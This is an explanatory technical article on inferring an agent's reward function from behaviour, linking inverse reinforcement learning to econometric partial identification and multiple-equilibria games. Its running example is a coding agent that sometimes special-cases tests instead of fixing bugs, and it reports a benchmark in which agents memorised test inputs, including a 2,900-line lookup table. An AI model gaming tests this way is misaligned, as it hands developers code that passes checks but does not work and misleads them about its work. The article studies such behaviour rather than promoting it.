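# Bounding the set of reward functions that fit an AI agent's observed behaviour

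## The problem: one record of behaviour, many possible objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a robot or an AI system. IRL represents the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and assumes that the agent tries to accumulate this reward over time. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so a record of behaviour rarely identifies a single one, but it can rule out many. The size of the remaining set depends on what one assumes about how the agent chooses its actions.

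Economists face a closely related problem when they infer the preferences of firms and households from market data. They have a developed theory for cases where the data only narrow the answer to a set, including games in which the same preferences can lead to several outcomes.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026) treat it as the common framework for the two fields they survey in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in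 state $s$.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ adds up what an action is worth, now and later:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards. An optimal agent takes an action with the highest $Q$. IRL infers the reward from the policy, which is the reverse of reinforcement learning.

The main difficulty is that behaviour in this equation depends on $Q$, which combines the immediate reward with everything the action leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating the two as the field's fundamental challenge. For example, an assistant that often asks its user questions may get reward from asking, or from what it can do with the answers.

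### A coding agent's record

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent several thousand similar tasks, each with a bug report and a failing test that the agent can read and run. In 60% of the tasks, the agent fixes the bug. In 30%, it special-cases the test, writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer without fixing the bug. In the other 10%, it stops and asks the user what to do. Nothing in the developer's logs distinguishes one task from another, so all of them count as the same state.

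The percentages are invented, but coding agents do take such shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature alone. Hidden tests checked features in combination, such as a database query that joins, groups and filters at once. Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line hash table that memorised the test inputs.

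Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimises for the tests at the expense of what the user wanted. The memorised table is hard to explain any other way, but the gap in general is more ambiguous. It was larger for weaker models, and a weak model that tries to build a working database may also fail to make its parts work together. Pass rates alone therefore can't show whether an agent had the wrong objective or lacked the ability to achieve the right one.

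Several objectives could explain the agent's 60/30/10 record. The agent may value only a passing test. A fix and a shortcut then achieve this equally well, so it chooses between them by habit or chance, and it asks when it finds no way to pass. It may instead value working software but sometimes misjudge its options, so that it chooses worse ones less often. It may also weigh working software against effort and take the shortcut when the bug is hard to find, a difficulty the agent can detect but the logs don't record. Or it may prefer asking whenever it thinks of it, but think of it only one time in ten.

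Each of these accounts can reproduce the record exactly, but they predict different behaviour once something changes. If the developer adds hidden tests and announces them, an agent that values only passing has a reason to stop using the shortcut, while an agent that merely misjudges may carry on much as before.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) introduced IRL in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and noted that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for it. A constant reward makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. And two substantively different rewards may both make the observed policy optimal because the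 agent never faced a situation in which they would lead to different actions. Potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state, produces another infinite family of rewards that fit the same behaviour.

More data of the same kind will not help, because a reward function has more unknowns than a policy has free numbers. A reward function has $|S|\,|A|$ entries, one for each state and action. A policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. Even an observer who knows the transitions and the discount factor is therefore short of one equation per state. In the coding record there are three unknown rewards and two free percentages. Another million tasks would make the 60, 30 and 10 percent figures more precise but would not supply the missing equation.

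This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert it learns from, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. But the ambiguity can matter when predicting behaviour under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern fitting behaviour under today's rules may fail when the rules change, because people adapt. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic. If the inferred reward partly reflects how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the country.

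IRL methods have commonly picked one reward from the many that fit. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, and later methods use other criteria. The result then depends on both the data and the criterion, and a reader who sees only the chosen reward cannot tell what each contributed. Keeping the whole set avoids this problem but gives a less definite answer.

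### One reward, many behaviours

The same payoffs can also be compatible with more than one outcome. Take two firms deciding whether to open a shop in a small town. A firm earns 1 if it opens alone, loses 1 if both open, and gets 0 if it stays out. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has two in which neither firm randomises. In one, the first firm opens and the second stays out, and in the other the roles are reversed. Even though the payoffs are completely known, they do not determine what happens. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) calls such a model incomplete because it lacks a mechanism that selects the equilibrium. If the first firm is the one that opens in 80% of such towns, the 80% is information about how the equilibrium is selected, not about profits.

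Ties can produce the same situation with a single agent. If the coding agent values only a passing test, then a fix and a shortcut are equally good in any task where both would work. Its reward is equally compatible with 60% fixes and 30% shortcuts or the reverse, so something other than the reward determines the split.

Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015), in *Combinatorial approach to inference in partially identified incomplete structural models*, call multiplicity of equilibria and the identifiability of parameters "conceptually distinct", and add that the first often causes a failure of the second. Parameters are identifiable if no other values would generate the same data. Multiple equilibria and a failure of identification can each occur without the other. Under softmax choice, where the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, each reward leads to exactly one policy,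 but many rewards lead to the same policy. Conversely, de Paula recounts how Bresnahan and Reiss estimated models of market entry despite multiple equilibria. The model may not determine which firm enters, but the number of firms that enter is the same in every equilibrium, so they used that number.

*Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria* (Cooper, 2002) gives an example, based on one by Boyan Jovanovic, in which the first problem does cause the second. Two people each decide whether to join an activity. Staying out has a payoff of 0. Joining has a cost $\mu$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 on each occasion, and brings a benefit $\lambda$ if the other person joins too. Both people see the cost, but the researcher does not. Both staying out is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by joining alone. Both joining is also an equilibrium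 when $\mu \le \lambda$. Let $q$ be the probability that they both join when $\mu \le \lambda$. The researcher then sees them join in a fraction $q\lambda$ of cases, and can learn this product but not $q$ or $\lambda$ separately.

Suppose people join 30% of the time and $\lambda$ is at most 1. If the researcher knows that people always join when they can, then $q = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, even though there are multiple equilibria. If the researcher knows nothing about $q$, every $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 1 fits, with $q = 0.3/\lambda$. No $\lambda$ below 0.3 fits, because people would join less than 30% of the time even if they always joined when they could.

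The constant reward in Amin and Singh's list illustrates both problems. It is one of many rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and it fits because any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward.

### The identified set

Both kinds of multiplicity have a place in one definition. Let $P$ be the observed distribution of behaviour, and let $M(r)$ be the collection of all distributions that the reward $r$ could produce under the stated assumptions. The identified set is

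$$\{\, r : P \in M(r) \,\}.$$

The identified set contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour, while $M(r)$ contains every behaviour that the reward $r$ allows, and either set can have several members. In Cooper's example, the parameter $\lambda$ takes the place of $r$, $M(\lambda)$ contains all joining rates from 0 to $\lambda$, and the identified set is the interval from 0.3 to 1. In IRL, the identified set is called the feasible reward set.

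Henry and colleagues describe three extreme cases. The set may contain a single value, which economists call point identification. It may contain every value, which means the data were uninformative. It may also be empty, which means at least one of the assumptions is false. If an IRL model assumes exact optimality and places no restriction on the reward, the set is never empty, because a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal. This check therefore cannot reveal a false assumption in such a model.

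An identified set is sharp if it contains no value that the data and the assumptions could rule out. The interval from 0.3 to 1 is sharp because, for each value in it, some $q$ reproduces the 30%. The interval from 0.2 to 1 would also be a correct bound, but it includes values below 0.3 that can be ruled out. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a set an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to compute and sometimes suffice, but they give weaker predictions and make false assumptions harder to detect.

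All these definitions take $P$ as known, so the 60/30/10 record stands for the agent's true long-run frequencies. The error from observing a finite number of tasks is a separate problem.

### Where the two traditions come from

Structural econometrics, which tries to recover preferences and beliefs from data on choices, goes back to the Cowles Commission, a research group of the 1940s and 1950s. Its members wanted quantities that would stay the same when policy changed. In 1950 two of them, Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, warned against choosing a model's assumptions just to make the quantity of interest identifiable. Molinari places the modern study of partial identification in the spirit of that warning. The economist Charles Manski began this programme in 1989, although statisticians had computed bounds of this sort since the 1920s. Also in 1989, Jovanovic's *Observable Implications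 of Models with Multiple Equilibria* addressed models that allow several outcomes. On Jovanovic's criterion, as Henry and colleagues report it, such a model is compatible with the data if some mechanism for selecting among the outcomes, known or not, would make the model generate them. Checking this directly means searching over all such mechanisms. In 2011 two groups of econometricians replaced the search, for finite games, with a finite list of inequalities, which is the core test.

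Ng and Russell had other motives for their 2000 paper. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find reward functions for building capable machines. Control theory had a precedent in Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on when a linear control system is optimal. Economics had a closer one in John Rust's 1987 work, which estimated rewards in sequential decision problems. Researchers in these fields later arrived at the same softmax formula from different starting points, and Rawat and Rust show the equivalence.

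Economists and IRL researchers interpret the formula differently, though. An economist who sees a 60/30/10 split will usually assume that the agent makes a definite best choice each time, guided by something the observer cannot see. Much IRL work assumes that the agent itself randomises. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) traces such differences to an "inference culture", whose aim is to understand the world, and a "control culture", whose aim is to act in it. That may be why econometricians' work on incomplete models has had little contact with IRL. No published work appears to apply the core test directly to IRL.

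### From a record to a set of rewards

Getting from the coding agent's record to a set of rewards, and then to a conclusion about the agent, takes six steps.

1. Choose a behavioural model, the assumed link from reward to behaviour. Exact optimality and softmax choice are the usual candidates. A third is that the agent takes the best action among those it happened to consider.
2. Derive the model's prediction set: all the outcomes it allows for a given reward and a given value of the latent variable, which is whatever affects the choice and escapes the observer. In a task with an easy bug the set might contain only the fix, and in another task both the fix and the shortcut.
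3. Test candidate rewards. A reward stays in the identified set if some selection rule, such as a way of breaking ties, turns its prediction sets into 60/30/10.
4. Allow for sampling error. The same percentages from 50 tasks exclude much less than they do from 5,000.
5. Narrow the set, by watching the agent under different conditions or by adding assumptions about the reward that one is prepared to defend.
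6. Use the set. If every reward left in it implies that the agent will take the shortcut when nobody runs hidden tests, the developer can rely on that prediction without knowing which of the rewards is the right one.

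## Computing the reward set when the agent is optimal or softmax-rational

Two behavioural models, exact optimality and softmax choice, each have a formula that gives all the rewards that fit an agent's policy. Both formulas assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Under exact optimality, the set of rewards depends only on which actions the agent takes, while under softmax choice it also depends on how often the agent takes them.

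### Exact optimality as linear inequalities

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the vector of these rewards and $P_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Label the actions so that $a_1$ is the one the agent takes in each state. Following the policy is then worth $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, with one entry for each starting state. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

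$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The observer knows everything here except $R$, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action.

The reward may also depend on the action. For that case, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, restate the condition in terms of two values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from the start. A reward is feasible if and only if

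$$Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s) \ \text{ when } \pi(a\mid s)>0, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s) \ \text{ when } \pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

The actions the agent takes must tie for the highest value. Action values are linear in the reward because the policy is fixed.

An invented world with two states, L and R, shows what such a set looks like. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, "move" takes it to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent always moves from L and always stays in R. Staying in R for ever is worth $10\,r(R,\text{stay})$, and moving there from L is worth $r(L,\text{move}) + 9\,r(R,\text{stay})$. The conditions on the two actions the agent never takes then become

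$$r(L,\text{stay}) \le 0.1\,r(L,\text{move}) + 0.9\,r(R,\text{stay}),$$
$$r(R,\text{move}) \le 1.9\,r(R,\text{stay}) - 0.9\,r(L,\text{move}).$$

These two inequalities describe the whole feasible reward set. Testing a candidate reward function means substituting its four values into them. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can answer questions about the set as a whole. For example, it shows that if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward for staying in L can exceed the reward for staying in R by at most 2/19, or about 0.105, even though the agent always leaves L. The reward function that reaches this limit gives 1 for moving from L to R and −1 for moving back, so the agent leaves L to collect the reward for the move itself.

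### The explicit form

The inequalities test a reward once someone has proposed it. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues also derived a formula that generates every feasible reward. A reward is feasible if and only if there are a function $V$ on states and non-negative numbers $\zeta(s,a)$ such that

$$r(s,a) \;=\; V(s) \;-\; \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \;-\; \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(a\mid s)=0\}.$$

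$V(s)$ can be any number, and it equals the value of following the policy from $s$. The second term subtracts the reward the agent expects from the next state onwards, which leaves the immediate reward that makes the action worth exactly $V(s)$ in total. The last term applies only to actions the agent never takes, because the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ is the amount by which such an action falls short of the best one. It may be zero, since an agent may never take an action that is just as good as the one it takes.

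The first two terms are a case of potential shaping, with $-V$ as the potential and zero as the starting reward. Shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged because the added amounts cancel along any path. An agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ receives the extra sum

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

which depends on where it starts and not on what it does.

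The formula also shows how large the set is. If the agent takes one action in each state, there are $|S|$ free values and $|S|(|A|-1)$ free penalties. These add up to $|S||A|$, the number of entries in the reward, so the data impose inequalities but no equations. Each additional action the agent takes in a state removes a penalty and adds an equation. If it takes every action in every state, only the values remain free.

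The coding agent with the 60/30/10 record takes every action, so all three penalties are zero. If the next task does not depend on what the agent did in this one, fixing the bug, special-casing the test and asking the user must all have the same reward. A 98/1/1 record would give the same set. An observer who assumes exact optimality therefore learns only that the agent is indifferent between the three actions, and learns nothing more from the percentages.

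### A change of environment separates equivalent rewards

In the two-state world, let the original reward be 1 for staying in R and 0 for everything else. The values are $V(L)=9$ and $V(R)=10$, and the penalties are 0.9 for staying in L and 1.9 for moving from R. We then shape this reward with a potential of 0 at L and 5 at R.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 0 |
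| Move from L | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 0.5 |
| Move from R | 0 | −5 |

The values become 9 and 5, but the penalties are still 0.9 and 1.9, so the agent again moves from L and stays in R. An observer therefore cannot use any record of an optimal agent in this world to distinguish the two rewards.

Now suppose the two actions swap effects at L, so that "stay" leads to R and "move" leaves the agent in L. An agent with the original reward picks "stay", reaches R and collects a discounted total of 9. An agent with the shaped reward picks "move" for ever, collecting 4.5 each time, for a discounted total of 45. It also leaves R if it starts there, although the actions at R work as before. Leaving gives a reward of −5 and leads to L, for a discounted total of 35.5, while staying in R for ever is worth only 5. Under the original reward, this agent gets a total of 0 from either starting state.

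The agent received 4.5, the discounted potential of R, for "move" because "move" led to R. After the swap, it still receives 4.5 for "move", although that action now leads somewhere else. As Cao and colleagues note, Ng and two co-authors showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process when the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state. With such a reward, the agent would have received the 4.5 for reaching R, whichever action led there. But a reward that depends only on the state and the action incorporates the old transitions.

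Metelli and colleagues wanted to use inferred rewards in a new environment, and dealt with this problem by assuming that every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the old environment also fits what the agent would do in the new one. The swap violates this assumption.

### Softmax choice and the missing potential

Under softmax choice, the agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. The number $\lambda>0$ is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the choice more even. The value of a state is now the soft value

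$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

which takes the place of the largest $Q$ and exceeds it by at most $\lambda\log|A|$. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

Cao and colleagues proved that this model leaves one free number per state. Fix the transitions, the discount factor, the temperature and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Then for any function $v$ on states, exactly one reward produces that policy with $v$ as its soft value:

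$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Any reward that produces the policy must have this form, which follows from writing $Q(s,a)$ as the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state and solving for the reward. Conversely, if the agent has the reward in the formula and we take $v$ as a candidate for its soft value, then $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this into the definition of the soft value gives $v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the soft value.

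Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the equation has no other solution by showing that it is a contraction, meaning that feeding in two different candidates gives results at most $\gamma$ times as far apart. Two distinct solutions would stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one. Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at the states where the gap between two candidates is largest and smallest.

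If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other leaves $u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)u(s')$ for some function $u$, so the rewards differ only by potential shaping. Economists had this result first. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) derived the exact degree of underidentification in models where random shocks to preferences make choices vary. Kang credits the theorem to both papers.

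For softmax choice, the term $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ replaces the penalty $-\zeta(s,a)$ used for exact optimality. Both terms measure how far an action's value falls below the value of the state. If the agent is exactly optimal, we know only that this shortfall is zero for the actions it takes and at least zero for the others. With softmax choice, we can calculate the exact shortfall from how often the agent takes the action in that state.

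The coding agent has only one state, so the free potential adds the same constant to all three rewards and the differences between them are fixed. Under softmax choice, a fix is worth $\lambda\log(0.6/0.3)\approx 0.69\lambda$ more than a shortcut and $\lambda\log(0.6/0.1)\approx 1.79\lambda$ more than asking. If we assumed exact optimality instead, the same behaviour would imply that the agent values all three actions equally.

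### Temperature, discount factor and normalisation

The theorem takes the temperature and the discount factor as given, because neither can be determined from the policy alone. Multiplying all rewards and the temperature by ten, for example, leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in units of the temperature.

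Abbring and Daljord (2020) say it is well known that choices do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions, and they say empirical researchers usually fix it at some value. Choices do not identify it because setting $v=0$ in the formula gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which fits the policy whatever the discount factor is. Under this reward every state has a soft value of zero, so the agent would gain nothing by looking ahead. If the reward is unrestricted, we therefore cannot tell from a softmax policy alone whether the agent plans ahead.

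Some conclusions hold despite this ambiguity. van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy can replace the unknown reward when comparing the total value of two policies. Shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference between them does not change. In the two-state world, an agent starting in L gains 9 by following its usual policy rather than staying there, under both the original and the shaped reward. The comparison assumes that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

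To get a single reward, economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, usually at zero. Kang calls this "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because every policy that softmax choice allows is still possible. But the choice of action can change what the reward predicts once the environment changes. In the two-state world, setting the reward of "move" to zero gives back the original reward, while setting the reward of "stay" to zero gives 9 for moving from L and −10 for moving from R. Both rewards fit the same behaviour. After the swap at L, an optimal agent with the second reward would choose "move" for ever, a policy worth 90, while one with the original reward would still choose "stay".

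### What other kinds of data leave open

A policy is only one source of information about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat each source as a function that turns a reward into data, and work out which changes to the reward leave that data unchanged.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
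|---|---|
| Softmax policy in every state | Potential shaping |
| Trajectories of a softmax agent | Potential shaping, and anything on transitions that cannot be reached |
| Policy of an optimal agent that takes every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Exact total reward of each full trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in the initial states, and anything on unreachable transitions |
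| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all initial states, and anything on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only changes on transitions that cannot occur |

The noisy comparisons come from a person who judges which of two trajectories is better and errs more often when their total rewards are close. The errors are useful because their frequency shows how close the total rewards are, while error-free judgments would show only which is higher. This advantage depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

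The row for optimal agents relies on Skalse and colleagues' assumption that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action it never takes must be strictly worse. This excludes the constant reward whenever the agent never takes some action. Metelli and colleagues don't make this assumption and keep the constant reward in the set. An agent that always chose the same one of two equally good actions would violate the assumption, and an observer who relied on it would rule out the agent's true reward.

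Skalse and colleagues attach rewards to whole transitions, which adds another ambiguity for policies. An observer of behaviour can learn at most the average reward of an action, not how it is divided among the states the action may lead to. This division can affect behaviour only if the transitions change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transitions have changed, a reward function can fit the old data and still give any average reward in the new environment. In the two-state world, "move" at L never led back to L before the swap. Attaching rewards to transitions removes the problem with the 4.5 reward, but the old data put no constraint on the reward for this new transition.

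Most of these sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in an unchanged environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons are the exception, because they give only an order and so do not determine which risks are worth taking.

### Estimating the set, and why it jumps

So far the observer has known the transitions and the policy exactly. In practice both come from samples. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible reward set under exact optimality. They count an estimate as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry, and vice versa. The task has $H$ steps, the rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the observer can try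 any action in any state. In the worst case, an estimate that is this accurate with probability $1-\delta$ needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,|S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+|S|\right)$$

samples. Trying every action in every state equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

The number of states increases the number of samples needed in two ways. There are $|S|\,|A|$ transition distributions to learn, and each covers up to $|S|$ next states. Because the set contains rewards that put high or low values on any combination of next states, the observer has to estimate each distribution as a whole. Earlier guarantees lacked the second factor of $|S|$, but they compared one chosen pair of rewards instead of the worst pair. Even with only 9 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$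 and $\delta=1/32$, the theorem's constants give a minimum of about 10,700 samples for the hardest case.

That count treats the policy as known. Estimating the policy adds a different difficulty because the explicit form depends on whether the agent ever takes an action, not on how often. Suppose a coding agent asks its user a question in one task out of a thousand, and otherwise chooses between fixes and shortcuts. An observer who has seen fixes and shortcuts but no questions concludes that asking is worth at most as much as the other two actions. After seeing one question, the observer must conclude that all three are worth the same. A reward of 1 for a fix, 1 for a shortcut and −1 for asking was in the set before the question. Afterwards, the nearest reward in the set is 0 for all three, at a distance of 1 out of a possible 2. This distance of 1 equals the upper bound that Metelli and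 colleagues prove for a one-step problem, so the bound cannot be improved there.

After 1,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that the observer has not seen the agent ask. After 5,000 tasks the chance is below 1%, but an even rarer action could still be missing. No fixed number of tasks is enough unless the observer knows a lower limit on how rare an action can be. If the transitions are known and the agent really took every logged action, missing actions can only make the estimated set too large, so the set is an outer region. A logging error that records an action the agent never took shrinks the set and can remove the true reward.

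Softmax choice removes this jump, because the estimated reward changes smoothly with an action's frequency. But the estimate depends on the logarithm of that frequency, which is steep near zero, so it is sensitive to sampling error when an action is rare. For an action taken 10% of the time, the standard error of the log-frequency is about 0.04 with 5,000 tasks and 0.42 with 50. If the action never appears, the estimated reward is minus infinity.

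Assumptions that narrow the reward set can also make it change abruptly when the estimated transition probabilities change slightly. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and each of two actions leads to either $s_+$ or $s_-$. If the agent chooses the action that leads to $s_+$ slightly more often, then $s_+$ must be worth at least as much as $s_-$. A tiny estimation error can make that action appear to lead to $s_+$ slightly less often, which reverses the inequality. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated sets can then be at least 1 apart, however small the error is. They find similar abrupt changes when the reward function must be the same at every step, and when the best action must beat the others by a fixed margin. Requiring a margin can also leave the estimated set empty.

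Researchers often handle large problems by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even under this assumption, and even if the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the number of observed actions needed to learn the feasible reward set grows with the number of states. Observing enough actions is therefore infeasible for a coding agent whose state includes the contents of a code repository.

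Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership in the set with a score. A reward's score is the amount the agent loses, measured by that reward, by behaving as it does instead of optimally. Feasible rewards score zero, and the observer accepts those that score below some threshold. This also removes the jump. Under the reward that assigns −1 to asking and 1 to the rest, an agent that asks once in a thousand tasks loses only 0.002 per task, so its first question hardly affects the score. With linear features, the amount of exploration their algorithm needs does not depend on the number of states. The drawback is that the data do not determine the threshold.

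### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

With a similar tolerance, an observer can also learn from agents known to make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal agent with several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some test drivers. The observer knows an upper limit on how much value each weaker agent loses compared with the optimal one.

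The explicit form stays the same, but the limits bound the penalties $\zeta$ from above. For every starting state, a weaker agent's expected discounted sum of penalties cannot exceed its limit. Suppose a second agent in the two-state world always stays where it is. If it starts in L, it incurs the penalty for staying there at every step, for a discounted total of $10\,\zeta(L,\text{stay})$. If its limit is 10, then $\zeta(L,\text{stay})$ is at most 1. The optimal agent's behaviour shows only that this penalty is nonnegative.

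Observing a weaker agent as well narrows the reward set only if that agent takes actions the optimal agent avoids and still does fairly well. Even then, the function $V$ stays free, so the ambiguity due to shaping remains. Poiani and colleagues find that estimating this smaller set takes more data than estimating the set from the optimal agent alone.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal agent altogether. Their observer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on the loss of each demonstrator $k$ and keeps the rewards that respect every limit. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, since a limit on losses would mean nothing without a fixed scale. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$. A reward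 $r$ is feasible if some function $v$ satisfies

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for all } s,a,$$
$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)\le\epsilon_k \quad\text{for all } k.$$

The first condition ensures that $v$ is at least the best achievable value, and the second limits how far each demonstrator falls below it. All the conditions are linear, so linear programming applies again.

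For the coding agent, leaving the scale aside, suppose that a fix is the best action. Then 0.3 times the shortfall of a shortcut plus 0.1 times the shortfall of asking must be at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a shortcut can be worse than a fix by up to 1/3, or asking can be worse by up to 1, but not both at once. Rarer actions can be worse, as under softmax choice, but the limit doesn't determine the exact amounts. The set also includes rewards that make asking the best action, as long as the agent loses little by asking so rarely. With $\epsilon=0$, only rewards that make the agent indifferent between these actions remain, as under exact optimality.

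Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues compare the set with the one a truly optimal agent would give, and measure the gap by the largest loss that the optimal agent's policy would suffer under any remaining reward. One bound on this loss depends on whether some weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to optimal behaviour, so several specialists can replace one expert. Another result doesn't need near-optimal behaviour, but it does require that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out and is close to that demonstrator's actual loss. An observer who sets generous limits as a precaution may therefore lose this guarantee.

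Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two common methods, maximum-entropy IRL and learning from ranked demonstrations, keep a fixed error while the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Their experiments in grid worlds and language-model fine-tuning agree with the theory.

The method relies on the declared limits, and the data provide little protection against a wrong one. A limit that is too strict can remove the true reward. The observer could not detect this mistake by checking for an empty set, because the constant reward satisfies every limit the observer could declare.

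## The core test for models that allow several outcomes

When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs do not determine which one the players choose, just as rewards do not determine which of several equally good actions an agent takes. Researchers long handled this by assuming a particular choice of equilibrium. Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*, showed how to test payoffs without such an assumption. Their test compares the observed frequency of every set of outcomes with the highest frequency that the payoffs allow.

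### Prediction sets and selection rules

In Galichon and Henry's framework, the researcher observes an outcome $Y$, such as which firms enter a market, and conditions $X$, such as the size of the town. The researcher does not observe the latent variable $\epsilon$, which might be the firms' costs. A parameter $\theta$ describes the payoffs. For each $\theta$, the researcher assumes a specific probability distribution $\nu$ for $\epsilon$, which gives how often each value occurs but not which value occurred in a given market.

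In a game, the prediction set $G(\epsilon\mid X;\theta)$ consists of the equilibria, and the model implies only that $Y$ is one of them.

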